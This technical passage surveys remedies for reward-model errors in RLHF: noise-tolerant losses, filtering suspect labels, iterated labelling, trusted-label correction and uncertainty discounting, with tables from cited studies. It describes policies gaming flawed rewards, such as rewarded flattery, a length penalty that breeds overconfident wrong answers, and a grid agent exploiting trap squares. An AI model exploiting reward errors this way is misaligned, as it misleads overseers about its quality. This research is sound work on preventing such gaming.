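A different loss function can also reduce the influence of wrong labels. Let z be the reward model's score for the answer labelled better, minus its score for the other. A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) equals a constant K. If L is the average loss with correct labels, random flips change it to

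(1 − ε)L + ε(K − L) = (1 − 2ε)L + εK.

If a loss is symmetric, meaning that its values at z and −z always add up to the same constant, and every label has the same chance of being flipped, below one half, then the reward model that minimizes the expected loss on the noisy labels also minimizes it on the clean ones. Here z is the reward model's score for the answer labelled better minus its score for the other. The standard Bradley–Terry loss is not symmetric. When a reward model correctly separates two answers by six points, a flipped label produces a loss of 6.0, which pushes the model hard towards fitting the mistake. The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^z), is symmetric and never exceeds 1.

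Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, compared the standard loss with the sigmoid loss on pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit should win. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter chat model directly on comparisons, using either DPO, which has the standard loss, or the sigmoid loss. GPT-4o-mini then compared the model's answers with reference answers.

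| Labels flipped | Digits, standard loss | Digits, sigmoid loss | Chat win rate, DPO | Chat win rate, sigmoid loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.8% | 91.2% | 60.3% | 63.3% |
| 20% | 73.9% | 85.6% | 58.3% | 63.5% |
| 30% | 66.2% | 80.9% | 57.0% | 62.8% |
| 40% | 58.3% | 68.8% | 55.5% | 60.7% |

The advantage on digits is large and clearly comes from tolerating noise. On chat, the sigmoid loss was already three points ahead with no added flips, so noise tolerance explains only part of its lead. Symmetric losses recover the order of the answers but not the size of the gaps between them, and the size matters under a KL penalty.

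The guarantee assumes that every pair has the same chance of having its label flipped. Nishimori and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic, because raters make more mistakes when the answers are similar. Their example of an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's is harder to handle, because a person who values GPT-4's style would give exactly the same labels, and the reward model will learn the preference even if the laboratory treats it as noise.

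### Discarding labels that look wrong

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, use a method that allows errors to depend on the example. Optimal transport finds the cheapest way to match two collections of items. Here, one collection contains the labelled examples and the other the reward model's predictions. Matching example i to prediction j costs

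(distance between their texts)² + (mismatch between label i and predicted score j),

where an existing language model supplies the distances. The method matches only a chosen fraction of the examples and leaves out the most expensive ones, whose labels tend to contradict those of similar texts. The best fraction is roughly one minus the noise rate, which a laboratory has to estimate.

After the researchers flipped labels in the training data, the method cut mean squared error on clean test labels from 0.083 to 0.063 on one dataset and from 0.089 to 0.057 on another. It also helped slightly after reinforcement learning, raising one policy's score on HarmBench, a safety test, from 0.727 to 0.745.

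The method risks discarding a minority's genuine preference. Pan, Yang and colleagues used an automatic tool to flag suspicious labels in public datasets, and it flagged 39% of HH-RLHF. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that the labels in that dataset follow two conflicting sets of instructions, so some labels flagged as wrong under one set may be correct under the other. The method can also let errors through. If raters consistently reward flattery, flattering answers with high labels resemble one another, and the honest labels look like outliers. The method's designers acknowledge that systematic errors could defeat it if they resemble clean patterns.

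### Averaging and a smaller KL budget

Averaging reward models reduces the errors that differ between them without changing the labels. It can remove errors caused by labelling mistakes only if the models are trained on separate labels, and it doesn't remove any bias they all learn.

A smaller KL budget is a poor remedy for noise that is normally distributed and unrelated to quality. With such noise, the true gain grows with the square root of the KL divergence, so halving the budget reduces the gain by 29% and leaves the same share of noise in the score. Stopping optimization sooner makes sense when the noise has heavy tails or is worse on bad outputs, though a KL penalty alone may not limit a heavy-tailed error.

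### Coverage error: new labels in rounds

For coverage error, the laboratory needs labels on outputs that the current policy produces. It optimizes for a while, asks raters about the new outputs, retrains the reward model and continues. Gao and colleagues worked out the expected benefit from their curve for reinforcement learning. Suppose the policy moves a total distance d, the square root of the KL divergence, in k equal rounds. Each round adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) to the gold reward, so the total is

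R = d(α − β log d) + βd log k.

Using k rounds therefore adds βd log k to the gold reward. With invented values of α = 1, β = 0.4 and d = 4.5, the gold reward would be 1.79 with one round, 3.04 with two and 4.29 with four. The term in α, which Gao and colleagues associate with selection for noise, does not change.

This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It also predicts that each doubling of k brings the same benefit, whereas the gains in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* soon began to level off. Real rounds enlarge the dataset, which may also reduce noise. To find out whether coverage was the problem, a laboratory can collect the same number of labels on ordinary outputs and compare the results.

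Labeling new outputs also requires choosing which ones to label. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found it best to choose pairs that the reward model scores almost equally, and to spend more of the labeling budget in early rounds. However, a synthetic judge supplied those labels, and people find close pairs hard to judge. In Sun and Shen's model of annotation, increasing the variance in answer quality fivefold can raise the share of correct labels from 73% to 84%, the same benefit as employing better annotators. Close pairs are therefore a good choice if raters are reliable, but risky if noise is already a problem.

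New rounds of labeling can do harm if the labels themselves are flawed. Raters who like flattery will approve of the policy's latest style of flattery, and the retrained reward model will then reward it more reliably. Simulations in which a gold model supplies the labels cannot show this harm.

### Misspecification: changing what the labels measure

If raters apply the wrong standard, the laboratory has to change the instructions, the raters or the information they receive. The shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, which collected ratings after the outcome, is good evidence that this can work. If the reward omits something, the laboratory can add a criterion or an input, as Tien and colleagues did when they told the reward model whether a scratch had occurred. If the old standards were sound, changing them means replacing good labels and may impose the experts' tastes on ordinary users.

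Counterfactual data, such as Crome's altered answers and pairs labeled as ties, is suited to a narrower fault, where the reward model responds to a feature that neither ordinary nor informed raters care about. It is the wrong remedy if the feature is useful, as extra length sometimes is.

Replacing every label may cost too much. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, use a small set of trusted labels to correct a large set from a cheap but biased source, such as an AI judge. Each training step uses three gradients, which are directions for adjusting the model:

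- g_T, from the trusted labels on a small batch of examples
- g_S, from the cheap labels on the same small batch
- g_L, from the cheap labels on a large batch

The step combines them as

g = g_S + a(g_T − g_S) + b(g_L − g_S).

The difference g_T − g_S estimates the cheap source's bias, and a fraction 1 − a of that bias remains after the correction. Setting a = 1 removes the bias on average but makes each step depend heavily on a few trusted labels. With abundant cheap labels, the value that minimizes the squared error is

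a = B² / (B² + S/n),

where B is the size of the bias in the gradient, n is the number of trusted labels in the batch, and S is the variance of the trusted gradients that the cheap labels cannot explain. If B = 1 and S = 100, a batch with 50 trusted labels gives a = 0.33, so two thirds of the bias remains. With 1,000 trusted labels, only 9% does. The method estimates the balance during training.

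In one experiment, Frankel and colleagues kept the human labels on 5% of about 80,000 comparisons and used weaker reward models to label the rest. The table shows accuracy on held-out human preferences.

| Cheap source | Agreement with people | Trusted labels only | All labels pooled | Correction with a = 1 | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
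| GPT-2-large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained scorer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Pooling the labels was worse than discarding the cheap ones once agreement fell to 66%. The last row is puzzling because a source that agrees with people only by chance should provide no useful signal, yet ABC-Align gained five points from it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a side effect on training rather than from correcting bias. The trusted labels here were also ordinary human preferences, so correcting a bias in those preferences would require labels from better informed judges.

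### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

Even an accurate diagnosis can lead to a harmful repair. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning against an open reward model more than twice its size. To counter any bias towards length, they subtracted λ/100 per token from the reward, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. They ran each setting four times, for 600 steps per run.

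| Measure after training | No length penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. A likely reason is that removing hedges shortens an answer. At λ = 8, dropping a ten-token caveat adds 0.8 to the reward, and reward models already tend to favour confident answers. The experiment also does not rule out that shorter answers left the model less room to recall the facts. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a laboratory that checked only length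 and multiple-choice accuracy would have judged the repair a success.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed test set cannot reliably detect this problem, even if the test includes the true reward of every answer. They construct four starting models for which the same corrected reward model gives identical test results. After optimization, one policy improves cleanly, another improves but picks up a different bias, a third swaps one bias for another without improving, and the fourth gets worse because the correction went too far.

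They also retested a published length correction on five reward models. Across all prompts in one test set, the correction reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the models now favoured shorter ones, and three of those four had a stronger length bias than before. As in Landesberg's study, the correlation across prompts was misleading about how the models choose between answers to the same prompt.

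Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on bias correction, and none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere. Lamparth and colleagues recommend running best-of-n or a short round of reinforcement learning with the corrected reward model, using at least two unrelated starting models. The laboratory should then measure true performance, length, confidence and sycophancy, and check whether the correction changed the overall scale of the scores. These checks can still miss a shift to a feature that nobody measures.

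### When the cause is unknown

A laboratory that has to act before it knows the cause can stop training early, which limits the damage from any error that grows with optimization. It needs an independent judge to know when to stop, unless it uses the stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues, which can give up much of the reward. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty affected the gold reward in the same way as early stopping.

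Penalizing uncertain outputs is a more selective precaution. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides an action's estimated value μ by a measure of doubt:

J = μ / (1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h)).

Here σ_m is the disagreement between several value estimates, σ_h is the disagreement between annotators, and λ, α and β are weights. In the main test, an agent crossed a 10 × 10 grid towards a goal worth 10 points. Three trap squares gave 4 points each, although the designer wanted the agent to avoid them. Discounting reduced the number of trap visits in the last 100 episodes from about 4,290 to 274, a 93.6% drop.

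The average reward also fell, from 166 to 1.2 per episode. Singha attributes this to avoiding the traps, but walking straight to the goal would yield about 8 points after step penalties, so the agent apparently seldom reached it. The figures for a smaller grid are also inconsistent. The paper gives the gap between observed and true returns as 3.2, but the returns it reports, 9.1 and −4.0, differ by 13.1.

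The annotators were simulated, and one annotator's ratings varied much more on traps than on other squares, which guaranteed disagreement where the reward was wrong. The method relies on larger errors coming with greater uncertainty. When all annotators and models agree on a mistake, it applies no discount, and Singha acknowledges that it would preserve systematic bias. The other tests used simulated walking robots, not language models, and training took two to three times the computing resources needed with a single estimate.

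Dividing by uncertainty also makes rankings unreliable when a reward model's scores have no natural zero. Suppose an uncertain answer scores 4 and a certain one scores 3, with divisors of 3 and 1. The discounted scores are 1.33 and 3, so the certain answer ranks higher. Subtracting 5 from both original scores should change nothing under Bradley–Terry, but the discounted scores become −0.33 and −2, and the uncertain answer ranks higher. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement, as Coste and colleagues did, avoids this problem. Any uncertainty penalty can still reject a good answer because it is unusual.

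### A worked diagnosis

Suppose a laboratory compares its trained policy's outputs with the starting model's outputs on the same prompts. The win rates below are invented.

| Judge | Policy's win rate | Drop from the row above | Likely reason for the drop | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reward model used in training | 80% | – | – | – |
| A reward model trained on separate data | 74% | 6 points | Error specific to one dataset | More pairs, a noise-tolerant loss or averaging |
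| The original raters | 66% | 8 points | Error that both models share | Labels on the policy's outputs, or counterfactual pairs if one feature is to blame |
| Informed raters | 52% | 14 points | Faulty labels | New instructions or raters, or a small set of trusted labels |

Half of the 28-point fall appears only when informed raters judge the outputs, so the laboratory should start with the labels. Averaging more reward models would treat only the noise, which accounts for about 6 of the 28 points. Informed raters could judge the policy's current outputs, which would also address coverage error. The original raters should judge some of the same outputs so that the laboratory can tell whether the new raters or the new outputs helped.

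This split is only approximate. Random mistakes by raters pull a win rate towards 50%, so they can look like an error in the reward models. If the original raters flipped one verdict in six at random, a true win rate of 74% would appear as 66%, and their mistakes in the test would account for the whole 8-point drop. Collecting several ratings per pair would help reduce this effect. With 1,000 comparisons per judge on different pairs, each drop also has a margin of error of about 4 points, and the informed raters' 52% would not be clearly different from an even split.

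The drops also depend on the scale. In log-odds, the scale that Bradley–Terry uses, faulty labels account for 45% of the fall instead of 50%. A small drop may also result from two large errors that mostly cancel. The 8 points combine several possible faults, including unfamiliar outputs, associations from pretraining and a reward model too simple for the task. Retraining on labels for the policy's outputs would help separate them.

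### From test result to remedy

| Test result | Likely cause | Remedy | Cost if the diagnosis is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reward model trained on separate labels scores the winners lower, and averaging improves quality | Noise | More pairs, a noise-tolerant loss or averaging | The laboratory pays to estimate a bias more precisely, or discards genuine minority preferences |
| Labels on the policy's outputs help much more than the same number on ordinary outputs | Coverage error | New labels after each round of optimization | Biased raters reinforce the policy's latest bad habit |
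| The original raters approve, but informed raters do not | Faulty labels | New instructions or raters, or trusted labels that correct the old ones | Experts' tastes replace legitimate preferences |
| One feature raises the score in every retrained copy, but neither panel values it | A learned association | Counterfactual pairs, followed by a test under optimization | The reward model ignores a useful feature, or the policy exploits another one |
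| The original raters still disapprove after retraining on labels for the policy's outputs | A reward model that cannot represent the judgement | A larger model or a missing input | Computing costs rise and the error remains |
| The results conflict, or no trusted judge is available | Unknown | Early stopping or a penalty on uncertain outputs | The policy loses real gains, and shared bias remains |
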